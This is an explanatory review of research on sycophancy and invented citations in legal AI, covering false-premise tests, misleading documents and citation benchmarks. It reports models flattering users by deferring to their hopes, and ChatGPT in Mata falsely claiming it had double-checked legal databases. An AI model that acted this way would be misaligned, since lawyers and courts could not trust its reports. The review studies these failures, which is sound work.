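Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and the suggested wrong answer 20 percent. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is ln 3, or about 1.1. After post-training, the probabilities might be 98 percent and 1 percent, for a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 2 will change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's. A model that seldom changes its answer may therefore give the user's opinion as much weight as one that often does.

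Every base model moved toward the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's opinion. This form of deference evidently comes from pretraining. It may help explain why a request that describes the desired holding produces a case with that holding, though the experiment did not test this.

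Base models largely stuck to their answers when the user wrote that they didn't think the answer was right, while every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model. Preference training did not always cause the increase. Tülu 3 gave in most often after it had learned from example conversations, and preference training then reduced this. OLMo 2, another open model, gave in more often after every stage of training.

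Information about the user can also affect the model's answer. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Their questions were not about case law, but a legal research tool that remembers whom a lawyer represents could plausibly have the same problem.

### Legal questions with a false premise

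In 2023, ChatGPT attributed a dissent to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. Dahl and colleagues tested models for this kind of error with two sets of questions, each covering 1,000 cases. They asked about the dissenting opinion of a judge who had not dissented, and what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not provide the requested information.

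The table shows the share of answers that accepted the false premise. For comparison, the last row shows the share that gave the wrong year when the Court really had overruled the case.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False dissent, Supreme Court | 69% | 34% | 99% | 0% |
| False dissent, appeals courts | 84% | 41% | 98% | 2% |
| False overruling | 53% | 82% | 100% | 3% |
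| True overruling, wrong year | 81% | 92% | 86% | 97% |

Llama 2 did well on the first three rows partly because it often denied that the case or the judge existed. Both were real, but Dahl and colleagues counted these denials as rejecting the premise. A model that rejects everything would therefore pass a test for false premises without knowing any law. When the premise was true, Llama 2 got nearly every year wrong.

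The results for the other three models show that a question with a false legal premise can lead a model to make a false legal statement. It is less clear whether the models were deferring to the user. The last row shows that they could seldom state correctly when the Court had overruled a case, so they probably could not identify which cases it had left alone. The test did not include a neutral question about whether the judge had dissented, which would help to separate deference from ignorance. Dahl and colleagues leave open whether the behavior is sycophancy or a more general error.

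### Clients who tell one side of the story

Most clients tell a story in which they are in the right. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such stories, using 461 Chinese and American court cases. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them and another as the court found them. A language model played the client and knew only the client's version. The model under test played the lawyer, asked questions for up to ten turns, and wrote a legal memo. Other models then graded the memo against the court's version.

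Two of the scores are relevant to sycophancy. Fact coverage is the share of relevant facts that the model gathered, and fact resolution is the share that it also treated correctly in the memo, for instance by noting that the client could not prove something. When coverage is high and resolution is low, the model has recorded the client's story without correcting it. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.837 for coverage and 0.583 for resolution.

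One client believed that an employer had underpaid their wages by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95 percent of the facts. The conversation supported every claim in its memo, so a lawyer who compared the memo with the client's statements would have found nothing wrong. But the model had adopted the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to that pay. The memo scored 0.1 for fact resolution and zero for addressing the legal issues.

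Another client, who gave short, evasive answers, complained about an online report with a photo. The model Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps in the client's favor, treating the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable, though the client had established neither. This is closer to inventing a case, because the model made up facts that the client's argument needed.

*DLawBench* does not give a rate of sycophancy or count invented citations. The gap between the two scores could also come from weak legal reasoning, since a model may repeat a client's mistake without noticing it. Testing the same facts with a client who hopes for the opposite result would help to distinguish sycophancy from weak reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

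The clients' manner varied between versions. Scores fell most when clients were deferential or reluctant to talk, and less when they challenged the lawyer. Missing information seems to have been a bigger problem than pressure from the client, which would probably have lowered scores most when clients were combative. However, the clients held the same mistaken beliefs in every version, so the comparison can't show how much those beliefs mattered.

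### Misleading documents

Users also influence a model through the documents they give it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents that the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer, for example by changing an effective date or removing an exception. The instructions allowed models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

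| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Most of the models scored lower than that when given altered documents, which means the documents led them to particular wrong answers. The models that made the best use of correct documents were also the easiest to mislead.

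Molfetta and colleagues call this citation sycophancy and consider law especially vulnerable to it. Their results for medical questions only partly support that view. With altered documents, the two GPT-OSS models scored above 50 percent in medicine, much better than in law, but the other five scored between 11 and 19 percent, about as badly as they did in law.

"Sycophancy" also describes this experiment only loosely, because no user expressed a hope or an opinion, and a model that relies on the text of a law rather than on its training is usually doing what a lawyer would want. The result is still relevant to misrepresented authority. If a lawyer uploads a draft brief that misdescribes a decision, the model may repeat the error because it treats the draft as reliable.

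### How firmly the user puts it

"Could there be a case holding this?" leaves more room for a negative answer than "Find me the case holding this". Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured the effect of such differences in wording. They added a short remark to each question that pushed the model toward one answer, and then the same remark pushing it away. The remarks contained no new information. Their score is

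*S* = log₁₀(*P*₊ / *P*₋)

where *P*₊ is how often the model gives the answer when the user pushes toward it and *P*₋ is how often it does so when the user pushes away. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to both, to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model gives the answer 80 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second, *S* is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A model that ignores the remarks scores zero.

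Six models answered 500 questions from each of three sets: moral disputes from Reddit, comparisons of two written answers, and debate topics. The scores were mostly positive and generally rose with the certainty of the remark. Commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared written answers, *S* rose from 0.28 for "Consider that maybe it's A, will you?" to 1.83 for "Consider that it's certainly A". At 1.83, the model chose A nearly 70 times as often when pushed toward it as when pushed away from it. Its score stayed close to zero when the remark was a question.

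Some models overcorrected. On the debate topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 when the user sounded certain, meaning it was less likely to give an answer when the user pushed for it. Reflexive disagreement would not help a lawyer whose position is correct.

Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly, and it made Llama more sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with worked examples that took the model through five steps. These included considering what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption. The examples brought most scores close to zero, but Claude Haiku disagreed slightly more with confident users, and its score went from −0.35 to −0.37.

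None of these questions concerned law, most had no correct answer, and each model could reply with only one token. A firm request for a case may plausibly produce more invented cases than a tentative one, but *SWAY* did not measure this.

### A test that changes only what the user hopes for

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether the answer a user wants changes what the model says. The proposal arose from *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the legal help that ChatGPT gave a woman who wanted to reopen a settlement. The tester gives a chatbot the same facts and the same neutral task twice, such as assessing a letter from the user's lawyer. The user hints that she hopes the letter is wrong in only one version. The tester then compares the two answers' conclusions, confidence, cited authorities, treatment of unfavorable law and recommended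 action.

Next, the tester changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the user signed the release, and this time the answer should change. Without this step, a chatbot could pass by giving everyone the same answer. A chatbot that disagrees by default also fails, and a refusal counts as an answer. Stanford Law School recommends repeating the test many times and testing whole conversations, because a system may pass on a single question and still drift toward the user's view over time.

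The proposal comes without results, and none of the legal studies above compares the invented citations that a model gives to users with different hopes. Such a study would have to measure how many cases the model invents and which side they support. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 100 times which authorities bear on whether a bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's time limit, and each answer contains at most one invented case. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

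| What the user reveals | Invented cases where it pauses the limit | Invented cases where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No hope either way | 20 | 20 |
| Hopes that it does (first possible result) | 36 | 4 |
| Hopes that it does (second possible result) | 54 | 6 |

The user's hope might change only which cases the model invents, or it might also change how many. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with the prompt "find me a case holding that it does" to separate the effect of the hope from that of the request.

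### How much sycophancy explains

A model can give a false citation without sycophancy. GPT-4 was wrong more than 60 percent of the time when Dahl and colleagues asked it only for the citation of a named case.

Nobody has directly measured how much a user's wishes raise the rate of invented citations. The possible increase was limited in 2023 models, because a model that is wrong 60 percent of the time on neutral questions can get at most 40 percentage points worse. The effect could be proportionally larger in a newer model that seldom invents a case when asked neutrally.

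There is better reason to think that the request determines which falsehood a model produces. In the trade secret experiment by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, several models produced a baseless argument for whichever side the instructions named. This could happen without any wish to please, since a text predictor would also continue a request for favorable cases with favorable cases. Agreement with the user's view seems more likely to matter when a model misrepresents a real case, because it may have learned the true holding and still misstate it to fit that view.

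Even if a user's wishes affect only which cases a model invents and not how many, they could increase the number that reach a court. A lawyer can put an invented case that helps the client in a brief without checking it, but has no reason to cite one that hurts the client and would probably look it up before trying to rebut it.

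## Why a model vouches for its own invented case

A lawyer who doubts a citation may ask the chatbot that supplied it whether the case is real. Schwartz did this in *Mata* and got the answer that ChatGPT's invented cases were real.

### What Schwartz asked and what ChatGPT answered

Schwartz gave the court screenshots of the exchange. The AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023), a copy of a blog post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the wording. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT answered yes and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for "the confusion earlier", although its previous answer had been a plain yes. It said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial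 legal databases. When he asked if the other cases were fake, it answered that they were real and also in reputable databases.

ChatGPT had no access to either database, so it had not double-checked anything. The software developer Willison (2023) argues in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that it wrote the most likely reply. People who are asked if they are sure often say they have double-checked, and he expects the training data to contain a huge number of such exchanges.

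ChatGPT also supported the cases by writing parts of them. The Volokh Conspiracy published Schwartz's sworn account in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. During his research, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the actual decisions and each time received a "brief excerpt" with a case caption, legal analysis and citations. After the court ordered copies, he asked ChatGPT for six of them and again got partial texts. He wrote that details such as the judges' names had made the cases look authentic.

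Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In his affidavit of May 25, he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he filed the cases or the copies. On June 6 he wrote that he had asked only after the court's order of May 4, when he already "highly suspected" that the case was not real. Castel counted the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith. On either account, Schwartz had good reason to hope ChatGPT would confirm that the case was real.

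### Three possible causes

The model may still lack the knowledge it lacked when it invented the case. Without a search, it can judge only whether the citation resembles real ones, and this one does because the model built it from common patterns. Most people who give a full citation and ask whether the case is real are probably asking about a real case, so "yes" is also a reasonable guess.

Alternatively, the model may be staying consistent with its earlier answers, which remain part of its input. Writers rarely cite a case, quote from it and then say it was invented, so a model trained to predict text will tend to keep treating the case as real. It might identify the same case as false if the earlier answers were not in its input.

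The model may also be telling users what they hope to hear, which would be sycophancy. The three causes predict different results if someone changes the conditions:

| Cause | Same question in a new conversation | User who hopes the case is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Usually still yes | Usually still yes |
| Consistency with earlier answers | More often no | Usually still yes |
| The user's hope | Depends on whether the new question reveals the hope | More often no |

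The exchange in *Mata* fits all three explanations. It counts against a simpler one, that ChatGPT answered yes to everything, because ChatGPT said no when Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake.

### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

The best-known evidence for consistency comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any U.S. senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. In more than 95 percent of answers, the first token was "yes" or "no", so the models committed to an answer before working it out. ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6 percent.

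When the models gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked only about the justification, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject.

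Asking the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer. They made no errors on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10 percent of the prime number questions and 30 percent of the flight questions. But in about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it supported its answer with a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

These percentages may overstate how well the models can recognize false claims. Every claim they had to check was false, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100 percent. The claims were also fairly easy to check by doing simple arithmetic, rereading the list of flights or recalling where a senator had studied. A model has no comparable way to check *Varghese* from memory. The experiment also did not measure whether a model stands by a false claim when the user questions it in the same conversation.

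Snowballing fits the excerpts in *Mata* better than it fits the assurances. Once a conversation contains a case name, a court and a holding, a model asked for the opinion naturally produces text that matches them. On May 27, 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese*. It sometimes wrote a realistic one and sometimes replied that it couldn't find any information about the case. This suggests that ChatGPT was less likely to treat the case as real outside Schwartz's conversation, as the consistency explanation predicts. But this was one person's informal trial, and OpenAI may have changed the model after Schwartz did his research.

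### Asking who wrote it instead of whether it exists

Detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who make up a story seldom invent the same details. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried this on academic references. They had each of six models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and three versions of Llama 2, list 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the web search on at least 99.

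The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked whether the reference existed, ten times in each of three wordings, and recorded how often the model answered yes. In the indirect method, they asked for the authors in three separate conversations, then had the model compare the answers in pairs and estimate how much the names overlapped. Overlaps of 100, 80 and 90 percent would average 90 percent, so the reference would probably be real. Overlaps of 0, 0 and 30 percent would average 10 percent and suggest an invention.

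In one example, the model said yes when asked whether a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked who wrote it, the model gave three names in one conversation and two entirely different ones in another. The models often named inconsistent authors for invented references and correct authors for real ones.

Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference. They suggest that changing how a model generates text could therefore reduce inventions, perhaps without changing its training. But inconsistent answers show only that the model has no stable memory of the reference's authors. The evidence of invention comes from comparing several conversations, and a model writing a single answer does not have that comparison.

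A lawyer could adapt the method by asking the model, in separate conversations, which judge wrote *Varghese* or how the dispute began. The question has to concern a detail that the model can't infer from the citation. Asking for the year would be useless, because the model can infer it from the volume number and would answer consistently even for an invented case. Even with a suitable question, a model can make the same wrong guess repeatedly, as Llama 2 did when it credited Joseph Story with far too many Supreme Court opinions.

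Real but obscure sources can also fail the test. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and 35.3 percent of the responses from five models released in 2026 were fabricated. When the reference was to a real paper, the models typically got the first author right and invented the others, so the author list could vary from one conversation to the next.

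### Checking legal citations from memory

*LegalCiteBench* included two tasks in which models without retrieval had to check authorities instead of supplying them. In the 5,474 error-detection questions, the model had to decide whether the citations in a paragraph of legal analysis were correct and fix any wrong volume, page or reporter. In the 6,377 case-verification questions, it had to decide whether the case cited for a legal situation was the right one and, if not, name the right one.

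The 21 models scored between 41 and 76 out of 100 on error detection and between 67 and 96 on verification, but all scored below 7 when asked to supply a court's citations. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often judge whether a citation "appears plausible" but cannot reliably produce the right one. Plausibility is a poor test for a case like *Varghese*, because a model made it up from plausible parts.

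The verification scores may not measure knowledge of case law. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91, compared with 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the DeepSeek model had scored 0.06 when asked to supply citations. A model that small can hardly have memorized more cases than Claude. Clues in the questions may have helped it, or GPT-4o-mini may have graded the answers too leniently.

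Mistral-7B had the highest verification score, 96. Chen and colleagues later told a version of this model and two others not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. After that instruction, 98.3 percent of the Mistral model's low-scoring answers still named a specific authority, down from 100 percent. The share fell from 100 to 62.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8 to 69.9 percent for Qwen3-14B. None of the three produced noticeably more correct citations. Evidently, a model can score well at checking someone else's citations and still give doubtful ones of its own.

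### Checking with a search

A search can supply the knowledge the model lacks. Liu and colleagues used a set of 1,300 short texts to measure how much this helps. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were models' statements of what a case had decided, taken from the data of Dahl and colleagues and checked by hand. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 390 of the 1,300 texts.

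Suppose a brief contains 10 errors and a checker flags 20 passages, 8 of which are errors. Its recall is 8/10, or 80 percent, and its precision is 8/20, or 40 percent, which gives an F1 of about 53 percent. The checker misses only 2 errors, but someone has to look up 12 correct passages. GPT-5 with search performed similarly.

| Model | Search | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
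| GPT-5 | Yes | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | No | 45.9% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Yes | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

With search, each model could look up citations on the web and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used its own software, while the other models used software that tracked which citations they had confirmed. Claude Code had the best F1 because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

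Search worked best for the kind of error in *Varghese*. Every model but the smallest, Qwen3-8B, found more than 80 percent of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also caught 95.2 percent of the misquotations and 83.2 percent of the misrepresented holdings, but only about half of the wrong page references. Free databases often lack the printed reporters' page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

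Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The test texts included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. Of those it did not flag, GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided. It also reached its 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of the texts, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. It may therefore not have finished checking a citation that it did not flag.

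### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose 20 of 100 citations are false. If a model calls all 100 real, its answers are worthless, because each citation still has a 20 percent chance of being false. If it recognizes every real citation and catches false ones as often as GPT-5 did without search, it will call about 88 citations real, and about 8 of those, or 9 percent, will be false. If it catches false ones as often as GPT-5 did after a search, it will call about 83 real, and about 3 of those, or 4 percent, will be false.

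Both estimates are probably too favorable for a model that checks its own inventions. Liu and colleagues created non-existent citations by changing a volume, reporter or page to an implausible value, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A model's own invented citation is one it rated as likely, so it should be harder for that model to reject from memory. A search avoids this problem if the model actually runs one and the user can open the decision it found. ChatGPT's mention of Westlaw and LexisNexis in *Mata* shows that a model can name a database without having searched it.

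Missing knowledge is the best-supported cause of false assurances. It explains why a model can confirm that a reference is real but name different authors each time it is asked, and why GPT-5 caught far more errors once it could look cases up. The tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers probably makes the problem worse, especially when a user asks for details of an invented case, but most of the evidence for this comes from questions about arithmetic, senators and flights rather than legal citations.

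The evidence is weakest for the effect of the user's hope, since none of these experiments varied it. Yao and colleagues did find that a user's doubts can change a model's answer. If Schwartz had told ChatGPT that he thought *Varghese* was fake, it might have agreed and apologized, but it might have done the same for a real case. Asking in a new conversation with neutral wording removes both influences, but the model still can't check the court's decisions without a search.

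## What changes with newer models and access to legal databases

If models guess at citations they have not memorized, a model that has learned more law should invent fewer of them, and a model that can search a legal database should invent fewer still. Tests mostly support this, though one newer ChatGPT model did worse than an older one. Many of the remaining errors involve real cases and laws.

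### ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. Their 92 drafting prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. In one example, the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" appeared with the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

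The share of false citations fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). These figures leave out real cases cited for claims they do not support, so the full error rates are probably higher.

The experiment does not show why the rate rose. The obscurity of the cases can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Obscure cases are harder to remember, so a model that cites more of them should make more mistakes, but GPT-4o cited the least-known cases of any model in the series and still had the lowest error rate. Its cases had a median as low as 105 citations, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark decisions. Changes in post-training might have made GPT-5.1 more willing to name a case when unsure, but the counts can't confirm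 this.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, which can cancel out a lower error rate. If errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

where *r* is the error rate. At 1.23 percent, a document with 10 citations has a 12 percent chance of containing a false one, and a document with 20 has a 22 percent chance. At GPT-5.1's rate, even 10 citations give a 49 percent chance.

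### Current models and Thai statutes

That series ends before the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families. *NitiBench+* had tested models from all three by mid-November 2026, using Thai statutes rather than American cases. It gave each model the facts of a decided case, asked how the law applied, and checked every section the model cited against the statute book. The table shows what share of the sections that models cited from memory did not exist.

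| Model | Invented sections |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal was the exception among the 13 proprietary models. Z.ai made it by training GLM 5.3 Flash further on law, but it invented only slightly fewer sections than the original.

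The models then had access to a tool that searched the statutes in force on the date of each decision. All 13 proprietary models (including FlashX Legal) and two open models from DeepSeek now invented few or no sections. Several small open models kept inventing them because they rarely used the tool or, like Qwen3-8B, never did.

Even the best models often cited real sections that the court had not relied on. With the search tool, the proprietary models found 69 to 88 percent of the sections the court relied on, but only 36 to 61 percent of the sections they cited were ones the court had used. Many of the extra sections were harmless, since they often came from the same law as the court's. A count of invented sections would miss real sections that were irrelevant.

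### Real laws cited for the wrong rule

A made-up section number usually belongs to a real section, so a model that guesses about statutes will mostly misrepresent real sections, whereas its guesses about cases will mostly be fabricated. A low rate of invented sections is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a statute.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues had 15 models answer questions without search, then used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 citations to numbered laws, articles and rulings. It rated 53.2 percent as correct, 45.2 percent as real but not supporting the claim, and only 1.6 percent as nonexistent. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 90.3 percent for GPT-5.4 itself.

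A legal team checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 percent of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. GPT-5.4 never flagged an answer whose citations the team found correct, so all the disagreements were over errors it had missed. The true share of correct citations is therefore probably below 53.2 percent. The 90.3 percent figure should be read with particular caution, because GPT-5.4 may have missed its own errors if it repeated the same mistakes about the laws when grading.

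The models had the most trouble with exact facts, as we would expect if they were guessing. Of the ten hardest questions that required a written answer, seven were about which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent law covers a given matter.

Asking several chatbots may not help much. On the multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent.

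Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three free models on two privacy laws. Companies and lawyers all over the world write about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is newer and much less discussed. Alrajeh asked the models in Arabic and in English which article of each law covers a given matter, and allowed them to answer that they were unsure or that no such article exists.

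| Model | Correct article, GDPR | Correct article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |

For the Saudi law, 60 to 77 percent of the answers were false citations. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so weak Arabic does not explain the gap. The models and instructions were the same for both laws, so the gap most likely comes from how well the models knew each law. The sample was small because limits on free use cut it from 720 planned responses to 372, of which only 55 came from Gemini.

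Nearly all the wrong answers were plausible. When a Saudi article covered the matter, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. The models also overused a few articles, wrongly citing Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, 12 times.

The models identified questions with no correct article 89 percent of the time for the GDPR but only 50 percent for the Saudi law. In 15 responses about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, such as data portability, they never attached the GDPR's article number to the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi government's regulations but not in the law itself, citing an article of the law in six of nine responses. Ninety-one percent of all the models' false citations came with a stated confidence of at least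 80 percent, so a confidence target of 0.75 would have stopped few of them.

### From a question to a cited answer

A search tool can supply knowledge a model lacks, but the answer can still go wrong at several points between the question and the citation. A lawyer might ask a research tool, for example, whether a bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's two-year limit for filing suit, as Mata's lawyers argued it did.

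The model has to start a search and write the query. If it skips the search, as Qwen3-8B did, it answers from memory, though the user may believe it consulted a database. The query can also favor one side. For example, "cases pausing the limit during bankruptcy" may return different decisions from "effect of bankruptcy on the limit".

A search program then ranks the documents in its collection. Some programs match keywords, while others turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and return the passages whose numbers are closest. Either kind may rank a decision about bankruptcy and some other deadline above the one that settles the question, because cases with similar wording can raise different legal issues. When 13 open models searched Thai statutes as they stood in 2026, the tool succeeded only 40 percent of the time in finding the sections that the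 court had used. Searching the law in force on the date of the decision raised this to 48 percent.

The tool also has to work out whether a document still states the law and how much authority it has. In a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister died. The court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015, and a model that read the new text gave the wrong answer for the old case. Across 428 questions in *NitiBench+* where an amendment had changed the rule, models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 when they read the current text instead of the old one. The sections they cited barely changed, so a reader who checked only the section numbers would have seen little difference.

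A court decision's text stays the same after a later court overrules it, and only some courts have the power to overrule it. Daniel Ho, a law professor who has tested legal research tools, described a generated answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had overruled the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do (Stanford Law School, *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment*, 2025).

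Next, the model has to read the documents correctly. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this step on its own. They gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-sentence description of it, of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The models had to label the description as supported, contradicted or not found in the decision. The best model reached 97 percent accuracy, but models sometimes accepted false descriptions. They were worse at noticing missing support than at spotting contradictions, and their accuracy fell most when a description mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. Language models wrote the descriptions, so real lawyers' errors may be easier or harder to catch.

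Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches citations. It may add something from memory that none of the documents contain, or cite the wrong document for a correct statement. Small error rates add up over these steps. If an answer depends on five steps and each goes right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 86 percent of the time.

### Tests of legal research tools

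Access to legal databases reduced hallucinations, but by less than the companies selling legal research tools advertised. Soon after adding AI models to their databases, these companies promised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of responses. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* puts the May 2024 rates at 17 percent for Lexis+ AI, 33 percent for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43 percent for GPT-4.

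Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "hallucination." Ho, who co-wrote the study, said some companies counted a citation as a hallucination only if the case did not exist. When his team asked one tool for cases by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge whom lawyers had invented as a joke, it returned *Luther v. Locke*. That case is real, so the answer was not a hallucination by the companies' definition, even though Wilgarten could not have written the opinion.

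A randomized trial described by LLRX measured errors in the finished work of 127 law students who completed legal tasks with different tools. Students using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as those working without AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

By the following year, a general chatbot with web search could match specialized legal products on accuracy. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80 percent for accuracy, and the legal products scored 78 to 81 percent. The legal products averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of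 their sources. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without AI, who scored 69 percent.

Because the graders could give partial credit, an average of 80 percent might come from many small omissions or from fewer answers that were completely wrong. These accuracy scores therefore don't establish that about one response in five contains an error, as LLRX concludes. The scores also can't show whether the tools in the 2024 test have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. An earlier Vals report included Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, but for tasks such as summarizing documents, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Companies could also withdraw before publication, which may have removed some weak results.

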